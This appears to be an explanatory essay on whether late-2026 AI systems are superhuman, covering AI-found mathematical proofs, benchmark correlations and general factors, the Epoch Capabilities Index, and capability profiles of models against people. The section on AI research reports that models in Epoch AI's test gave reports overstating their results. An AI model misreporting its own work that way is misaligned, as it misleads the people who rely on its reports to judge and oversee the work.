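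Specialists knew of the Banach-space examples for decades without finding one in Hilbert space, so the precedent did not make the idea obvious. Still, these results look like very good work within human mathematics, and none has yet required experts to learn a new kind of reasoning.

### Whether people can follow the proofs

Nobody has read the full Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore reports that the ordinary written version is about 60,000 pages long.

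No person understands this proof, but much of the difficulty is its length, which a mind could overcome by being faster rather than better. A mathematician who needed an hour for each of the 60,000 pages would take 30 working years to read them. At a million times normal speed, the reading would take less than four minutes. The proof also shrank to less than half a percent of its original number of lines in five days, so its initial length is a poor measure of how hard the ideas are. Alpöge expects it to become far simpler still.

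Mathematicians often need years to find a good explanation of a result. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao calls this "canonicalization", giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Finding an argument is much harder than following one, so if experts eventually teach the Riemann proof in a graduate course, that will show that people can understand it without showing that they could have found it.

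The five-page paper on invariant subspaces is easier to judge. Anthropic's researchers could read it and improve its presentation, so the argument is clearly within human understanding. In one way it is the most impressive of the three results, because people had missed a short answer, but it is also the weakest evidence for strong superhumanity. A person with much more time would probably find a short argument made of familiar parts.

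Some philosophers think that an unreadable proof hardly counts as one. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson takes a milder view in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He writes that proofs used to be a good sign that somebody understood a problem, and that they lose some of that value when a machine can produce them without adding to human understanding. He therefore wants universities to give more credit for good explanations. Both objections are about the purpose of mathematics, and the theorem is true whether or not they are right. But they do identify something missing, since the model hasn't yet explained to people why the theorem is true.

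### Speed, breadth or insight

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the Riemann proof came from search. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which came from examining far more possible moves than a person can. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. On this view, the model searches much as a human would but without tiring, which is close to weak superhumanity.

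Blind search can't be the whole explanation, however. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 possible texts of 1,000 characters, and a searcher a million times faster only reduces that exponent by six. Any searcher who finds a real proof has to ignore nearly all of these texts. Knowing what to ignore is a large part of what people mean by mathematical talent, so calling the process "search" leaves open whether speed or quality made it work.

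Zador also argues that the search was unusually wide, and tried to measure its breadth. With Claude's help, Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. Two of the proofs came from AI and three from people, including a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%.

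The measurement is rough. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically, using the names of files and of the results inside them. The Riemann proof builds directly only on Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics in Lean, so its files must also contain any established theory that Mathlib lacks. Some of the 12 fields may therefore be textbook material that a human author would cite. Five proofs are also too few to compare AI and people in general.

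Alpöge's account supports the importance of breadth more directly. Alpöge knows a great deal of number theory but had little mastery of the particular theory of symmetric functions that the proof needed. Claude had mastered that theory and could continue where Alpöge's expertise ended. Together they combined an argument from function fields with tools from a distant part of the subject. A sped-up person could also have learned the theory of symmetric functions, but would first have had to suspect that it mattered.

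In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) calls the proof a possible "Move 37" moment, after a move in the board game Go that human experts thought was a mistake until it helped a computer win. The chain of √X theta lifts is the best candidate for such a move. If experts conclude that no existing line of thought led towards it, the case for a new kind of insight will be stronger. For now, breadth explains the Riemann proof at least as well as a new kind of insight does, because the model combined known tools from areas that few people master together. Breadth explains the invariant subspace result less well, since a five-page construction probably doesn't draw on a dozen fields. Persistence or good judgment about what to try seems a more likely explanation for that result.

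### Why AI research has been harder

If these systems had better minds in general, they should also be good at inventing things outside mathematics. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results.

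Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test but did not fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, the agents succeeded at the engineering, which a computer can test by running the code, and failed at the part that needed an expert's judgment.

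Quick and certain checking would explain much of this contrast. The 17-million-line Riemann proof consists of 175,187 files, called modules. A model that got each module right 99.99% of the time would still produce about 18 faulty ones, and any one of them could ruin the proof. Lean identifies the faults, so the model can repair them and continue. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

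An experiment in AI training costs more than checking a proof in Lean, and its answer is less certain because measurements have random error, which Lean's checks do not. Suppose a model tries 200 new methods, none of which makes a difference, and each measurement has a typical random error of one point. The best of the 200 will appear to give an improvement of about 2.7 points. A model that reports its best result without repeating the experiment will therefore overstate it. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results too, though they may have had other reasons.

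But checking can't be the whole difference. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but it can't help a mathematician choose which of 20 strategies to spend another month on. Somebody still had to think of the chain of theta lifts. And people have been able to check short proofs by hand for centuries, yet they hadn't found the five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem.

The comparison is unfair in other ways too. The mathematical results came from internal models that were probably stronger than the two models in Epoch AI's main test. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes proof, while Epoch AI allowed thousands. Alpöge also gave Claude expert guidance. Separating these causes would require giving the same model the same budget and the same amount of human help on both kinds of problem.

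The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Epoch AI's test fits that description at least partly, since it had a measurable score, but the models did badly on it in October. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over to ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding.

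A person is better than Vinge's dog at mathematics, but also at planning, inventing tools and judging whether an idea is worth pursuing, and this advantage doesn't depend on having a computer to check each answer. The mathematical results of late 2026 show a very large lead over people in a field where a model can quickly and easily find out that it is wrong, but they don't show a general lead like the one people have over dogs.

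## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

People are better than dogs at nearly every kind of thinking that Vinge had in mind, so nobody needs a scale to say which has the better mind. Language models and people are harder to compare because each does better on some tasks. To call either better overall, we need a way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. For more than a century, psychologists have had a similar problem in comparing people, and researchers now use their methods on models.

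### The general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single underlying ability, general intelligence or g, explained this. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

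The calculation starts with correlations. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move exactly in step and 0 if a high score on one test says nothing about the other. Suppose four models take a maths test and a coding test:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Total | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
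| B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 140 | +20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 140 | −20 |

The correlation between these two tests is 0.8. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, and each test's weight is called its loading. The first principal component uses the weights that capture as much of the variance as possible, where variance measures how spread out scores are. Here the two loadings are equal, so the first component ranks the models by their total scores. It explains 90% of the variance. The second component is the difference between the two scores and explains the other 10%.

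Models C and D have the same score on the first component, although C is much better at coding and D is much better at maths. A component can explain 90% of the variance and still leave out the differences that matter most to someone choosing between two models.

The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, then

share explained by the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

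The first principal component would account for 50% of the variance in two tests even if they were unrelated (r = 0), and for 20% in five unrelated tests. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random scores. They count a component as real only if it is larger than random scores would usually produce.

Among people, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in test scores, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer distinguishes this pattern from its cause. People may have one general ability that helps on every test, but scores would also correlate if each test drew on an overlapping selection of many small abilities.

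### How closely models' scores agree

Epoch AI has measured the correlations between language model benchmarks by comparing only the order in which each pair of benchmarks ranks the models. The median rank correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. A model's rank on a maths benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as its rank on another coding benchmark would be.

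However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. Comparing models from many years raises the correlations, because almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

Studies using principal component analysis find a strong general factor in models' benchmark scores, but their estimates of its size differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, and up to three components were larger than random data would produce. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), it took two factors to explain more than 90% of the variance across 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with fewer than a quarter of the possible scores available.

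Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its main loadings were all positive and of similar size, so it measured general benchmark performance. The second component, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that did well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and advanced maths. The analyst couldn't interpret this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

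*Claudiness* suggests that a developer can improve some abilities without improving the rest equally. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at maths, where it had made no similar effort.

### What the general factor might be

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. Models might have one deep ability that improves everything else when developers raise it, or they might have many unrelated abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treated the question as open in August.

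"Better mind" would have a clear meaning, at least for models, if their intelligence were a single underlying ability. If it consists of many separate abilities, the phrase is shorthand for many improvements that happened to occur together.

Model size is another possible explanation for the dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard and concluded that this factor seemed to stand in for the number of parameters in each model. Larger models did better at nearly everything, so when a calculation left size out, the effect of size looked like an ability.

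Children show the same effect. Among five- to fifteen-year-olds, vocabulary, running speed and skill at arithmetic all correlate because older children are better at all three. A single number would predict every child's scores fairly well, and it would mostly measure age. A retired professor might have a larger vocabulary than any of the children but run more slowly than most of them, so no position on that scale would predict both of the professor's scores.

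Release date affects models' scores as age affects the children's, and Krakauer measured how much of the general factor it accounts for. The study used complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and hard science questions. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted from each score the value expected for the model's release date and repeated the analysis. The average correlation between benchmarks was now 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, as the formula above predicts. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark were usually good for their date on the others, so the general factor isn't only a result of progress over time.

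Krakauer also asked whether the factor was weakening over time. Excluding the hard science questions gave 22 models with complete scores on four benchmarks, and Krakauer grouped these models by period.

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
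| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is not reliable, because the 64% figure rests on only four models. Four models can differ in only three independent directions, so three components must account for all the variation in their scores. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component that explains about 60% of the variation. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the result descriptive.

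The best evidence is for a smaller decline. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores in the period to March 2024 and 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising. In both periods the general factor was larger than random scores would produce, but that test doesn't establish whether the drop between them was more than chance.

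Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others. After removing the first component, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing that component nearly guarantees a negative average. If we subtract each model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests of equal spread, the average remaining correlation has to be −0.25. However, competition maths and hard science were still positively correlated, as were programming and school arithmetic, which suggests at least two groups of abilities under the general factor.

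### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components are awkward to calculate when most models have taken only a few of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this, which Epoch AI now uses for its Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

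A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. With a slope (α) of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below should score 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark.

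The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Capability also accounted for 85% of the variation in a different kind of measure, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, while scores on the hard science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%.

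Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. It arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model ranks higher for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The difficulty rating doesn't depend on how hard people find the benchmark.

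### Why people don't fit on the models' scale

In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people on the same scale as AI models by treating groups of people as additional models. When it included all the benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, which had been hard for models, so good scores on them led to a high capability estimate. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

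Missing data explains part of this. When the Lab assumed that better-educated groups would have scored 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average people. But missing scores can't explain everything. Suppose a person beats a model on a common-sense test and the model beats the person on a science test. In the formula, a higher expected score on any benchmark requires a higher capability, C. The person's C would have to be both higher and lower than the model's, so giving each of them a single number can't fit both results.

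For its main results, the Lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy from its set of 38. The remaining 30 gave a sensible order, with average people at 0.55, experts at 2.54, GPT-5 at 2.81 and top performers at 4.53. The Lab presents this as a scale for technical and scientific tests only. We can't use it to judge whether GPT-5 had a better mind than an expert, because the Lab removed some of the tests where people did best.

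Some of the reversals have since disappeared. For example, the best models now score well above the 77% that average people get on ARC-AGI-1, one of the eight benchmarks. Other reversals still appear in recent data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that a version of the index with four abilities instead of one predicted scores left out of the calculation much better.

Studies of individual questions also find that models and people find different questions difficult. *RIDE* (2025) compared the difficulty of 2,000 maths problems for 35 models with human difficulty ratings and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. *HUME* (2025), which compared people and models on 19 language tasks, found a higher correlation of 0.52.

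Models can be ranked on a common scale because they resemble each other, and the same is true of people. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the two scales correlate only weakly, and that people are noticing this when they call AI jagged. People would seem just as uneven to another species. Lewis imagines a bat scientist concluding, "Humans: astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

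### Order without equal steps

Even among models, a ranking doesn't show how much better one is than another. That requires an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. According to Lewis, no measure of AI puts capability on an interval scale.

A rise in a benchmark score from 40% to 50% might take a small improvement or a huge one, depending on which questions the benchmark contains. Differences in Elo ratings, which chess players use, are meaningful, but they measure the chance of winning. A computer that never lost to a person would have an infinitely higher rating without being infinitely better at chess. A model's accuracy at predicting the next token can also be measured precisely, but Lewis compares it to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence without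 being proportional to it.

Epoch AI says that its index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the assumed curve creates these equal steps. With a slope of 1, a model that improves from 50% to 73%, then to 88% and then to 95% gains one unit each time. With a straight line, the same improvements would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would seem to slow. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and Lewis notes that it fitted the data as well as the original curve. The choice changes the broad picture of progress very little, but we can't determine from the scores which steps are equal.

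Lewis has a more serious worry about the benchmarks, which change as models do. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. Around then, developers introduced reasoning models and researchers released many new benchmarks that test reasoning. By Lewis's rough estimate, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the acceleration might therefore come from the change in tests, though Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive.

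METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which are real units with a true zero, but that doesn't make it a proportional measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks become harder for them, so a steady improvement in ability would look exponential when measured in minutes.

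This creates a difference between Vinge's two terms. One mind can be exactly a million times faster than another because time has equal units, but nobody can say what a mind a million times better would be. Strong superhumanity only requires ranking minds, since Vinge asks whether a mind surpasses ours. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, however, has to be "vastly" smarter than humans, and without an interval scale nobody can say when a lead becomes vast.

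### The argument against any single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject both ranking intelligence on one scale and measuring the steps between ranks. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general if it covers more goals and environments. But there are an enormous number of goals and environments, and there is no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One reasonable formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one could give it a very different number.

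Two acceptable ways of weighting the same scores can produce opposite rankings. Suppose a model scores 90 for knowledge and 40 for judgment, and a person scores 50 and 70. If both abilities count equally, the model's average is higher, 65 to 60. If judgment counts twice as much as knowledge, the person's average is higher, 63 to 57.

One could choose weights that suit human life, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this hard to justify as a general standard. People are good at the tasks they need to do where they live. They can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they don't usually count these limits as failures of intelligence.

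The philosophers build on work by Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some things and deficient at others. She includes chatbots, which are too broad to count as narrow AI but have too many gaps to be superintelligent. She also warns against expecting a machine that thinks just like a person to arrive before superintelligence. On a single scale, a system that went from below people to above them would have to pass the human level, but its mix of abilities at that point could be very unlike a person's, and people waiting for something familiar might not notice.

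Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that any such level exists. They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which resembles human intelligence, from "strange" intelligence, which doesn't. An intelligence can be familiar in what it does, how it does it, or both. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to people than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest that people have met. The distinction is openly centred on people, but it describes how similar a mind is to theirs, not which mind is better.

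An image-recognition program might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do. If intelligence were ranked on a single scale, this mistake would suggest that the program is far below people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistake to an optical illusion, which fools people without proving that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent IQ score doesn't show that a system has the other abilities that the score would suggest in a person.

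### How much one number predicts

One reply is that a number that predicts so many different scores can't be arbitrary. Epoch AI computes the capabilities in its index from the scores, without anyone deciding how much maths should count relative to coding. And if all the abilities in a group rise together, any reasonable choice of weights gives nearly the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly.

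This defence of the index is good for comparing models over several years, because GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 on practically any weighting. It is weaker when models are close together. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, when the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. Differences between abilities can then matter more than the overall score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 155 in general but 160 in maths. When the index started, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

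The predictions are also less independent than they sound, because the researchers got the 71% and 81% by comparing the formula with the same scores they had used to set its values. Removing the effect of release date would probably lower both figures, as it lowered Krakauer's from 90% to 77%. The result for time horizons is more convincing, because the researchers fitted that relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest.

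Predicting one model's scores from other models' scores doesn't help to rank models against people. The index works because a model that is good at graduate-level science is usually good at common-sense questions too. It would also work for people, because the same two abilities go together in them. But a person and a model with the same science score can differ greatly in common sense, and which one ranks higher then depends on how the index weights the two abilities.

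The weights wouldn't matter if a system did at least as well as people on every task that anyone wanted to count, and better on some, because it would then rank above them on any scale. People have nearly this advantage over dogs, apart from tasks such as following a scent, which is why Vinge's example is so persuasive. No language model had this advantage over people by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 could answer far more exam questions than any person but was worse than experts at judging when its work was finished, so whether it had the better mind still depended on which tasks one counted.

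## How capability profiles are built and what they show

A capability profile gives a system a separate score for each of several abilities. Researchers then don't have to decide how many correct exam answers make up for one lapse of judgment, but they still have to choose which abilities to include and how to measure them. Some start with a theory of what abilities a mind has and find tests for each one. Others start with existing test scores from models and people, and calculate which abilities would explain them.

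### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), starts from theory. It lists ten faculties that research in psychology and neuroscience suggests are important for intelligent behaviour. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

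To build a profile, researchers would test a system on many tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. The tasks would stay secret so that developers couldn't train systems on them, and an independent group would check both the tasks and the results. Because this protocol compares each system with individuals, it avoids a flaw in AwarenessBench, which compared single models with averages of 12 people.

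Testing people and AI systems under equal conditions can still leave it unclear what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people use the system as a whole. But if a system looks up the answers to history questions, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

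Burnell and colleagues treat a score above the human median on all ten faculties as a sign that a system can match at least half of the sample. Few people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal curve, about one in eleven would be. A system could therefore fall below the median on a faculty or two and still be no more uneven than most people.

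The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks too patchy to profile real systems reliably, and many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that introduced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Metacognition is close to what Mollick found lacking in Claude Fable 5.2. It is one of the most likely remaining weaknesses of language models and is currently one of the hardest to measure.

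Research on language models is similarly lopsided. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 conference papers about language models into 14 domains of ability. About 22% of the papers directly studied the understanding of meaning in language and 21% studied reasoning, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. The 14 domains include creativity, moral reasoning and cultural competence, none of which is a separate faculty in DeepMind's framework. Both teams started from research on human cognition, so such research evidently doesn't settle which abilities a profile should contain.

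### GPT-5's score of 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two real models. It defines AGI as an AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The profiles cover ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system with all 100 would count as AGI.

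| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had none, and another 13 from reasoning and mathematics. Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, which requires a system to keep learning from new experiences.

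The total depends heavily on which domains are included. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points (90%) in four domains: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. It earned 21 of the 60 points (35%) in the other six. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A system with a total of 90% might still have no long-term memory, which would severely limit what it could do.

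A model can score at most ten points in each domain, however far it exceeds an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. The profile can therefore show where a system is worse than people, but not how much better it is elsewhere. That suits a definition of human-level AI but makes the profile a poor test for strong superhumanity.

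Pass marks can also hide progress. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports results on part of one of these, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning.

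Separate scores are useful for finding out why a system fails. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott describe how the models of 2025 did worse than most people on an IQ test made of visual patterns. When given the same patterns in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models probably had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them. Someone who knew only the score on the visual test might have concluded that they reasoned badly.

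A strong ability can also disguise a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories can seem to remember by rereading a long record of its earlier work at every step, until the record becomes too long to handle. The handbook that Claude Fable 5.2's agents wrote for themselves had a similar problem.

### What has changed since GPT-5

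The 57% score is for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. A year later, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a score for a newer model.

Newer models could probably earn some of GPT-5's missing points easily. The definition gives four points to a model that, without using the internet, makes up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott. Gemini 4 Argon might pass, since it rarely guessed on AA-Omniscience, though that is a different test. GPT-5 also fell three points short on discovering hidden rules and adapting to feedback. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require both, and the best models of late 2026 play them almost perfectly when they can keep their earlier reasoning.

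Long-term memory is likely to remain the weakest domain, because a language model's adjustable numbers still don't change while it works. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning would need a breakthrough, but ordinary engineering could probably fill the other gaps. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

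In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". Neither defined AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence about the model with tests that researchers have proposed. It found results for several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on others.

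The comparison also separates GPT-6 Astra from the stronger internal model that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because one system may lack an ability that another has demonstrated. For the same reason, a profile that combined the best score any model has achieved in each of DeepMind's ten faculties would describe a system that doesn't exist.

### Calculating abilities from scores

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab took the other approach and inferred abilities from existing scores. Its earlier single scale for people and models ranked average people above experts when the lab included every benchmark. In September 2026, the lab published a version with four abilities.

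Each benchmark in this version has a difficulty and four positive weights, which describe how much each ability counts. The calculation multiplies a test-taker's abilities by the weights, adds the results and subtracts the difficulty. An S-curve, the same kind that Epoch AI uses in its index, turns the answer into a number between 0 and 1. The last step allows for lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 25%, so the curve has to start at 0.25 instead of 0:

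expected score = guessing floor + (1 − guessing floor) × S-curve(weighted abilities − difficulty)

Suppose there are only two abilities, puzzles and knowledge. A person has abilities of 1 and −1, and a language model has −1 and 2. A puzzle benchmark has weights of 2 for puzzles and 0.2 for knowledge, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing. The person's weighted abilities are

2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.8

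which the S-curve turns into an expected score of 0.86. The language model's are

2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.6

which gives 0.17. A knowledge benchmark with the two weights swapped reverses the order:

| | Puzzle ability | Knowledge ability | Score on puzzles | Score on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | −1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Language model | −1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

As with the Lab's earlier scale, no single ability number could produce both rankings. If the knowledge benchmark offered four options per question, guessing would raise the person's expected score from 0.14 to 0.36 but would barely change the model's.

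Adding up the weighted abilities lets a strong one make up for a weak one. On a benchmark that gives puzzles and knowledge a weight of 1 each, the person's abilities cancel out and give a score of 0.50, while the language model scores 0.73. An alternative is to put each ability through its own S-curve and multiply the results, so that a test-taker needs both abilities to score well. The person would then score 0.20 and the model 0.24.

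The Lab tried multiplying instead of adding, but the calculation didn't converge. A version between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions, so the Lab kept the sum. Adding may be more realistic for an exam, where a candidate can make up for a weak topic with a strong one, than for a freelance project that fails if one essential part is wrong.

### What the four abilities show

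Nobody knows the abilities, weights or difficulties in advance, so a computer looks for many sets of values that could plausibly have produced the known scores. The spread among these sets indicates how uncertain each ability estimate is. The Lab also included nine groups of people as test-takers, which it calls human tiers, ranging from average people to committees of experts.

The calculation produces four unnamed abilities. The Lab named each one by looking at which benchmarks depended most on it and least on the others. The table's comparison with people uses data through August 2026 and most of the Lab's runs.

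| Ability | Examples of benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no recent models tested |

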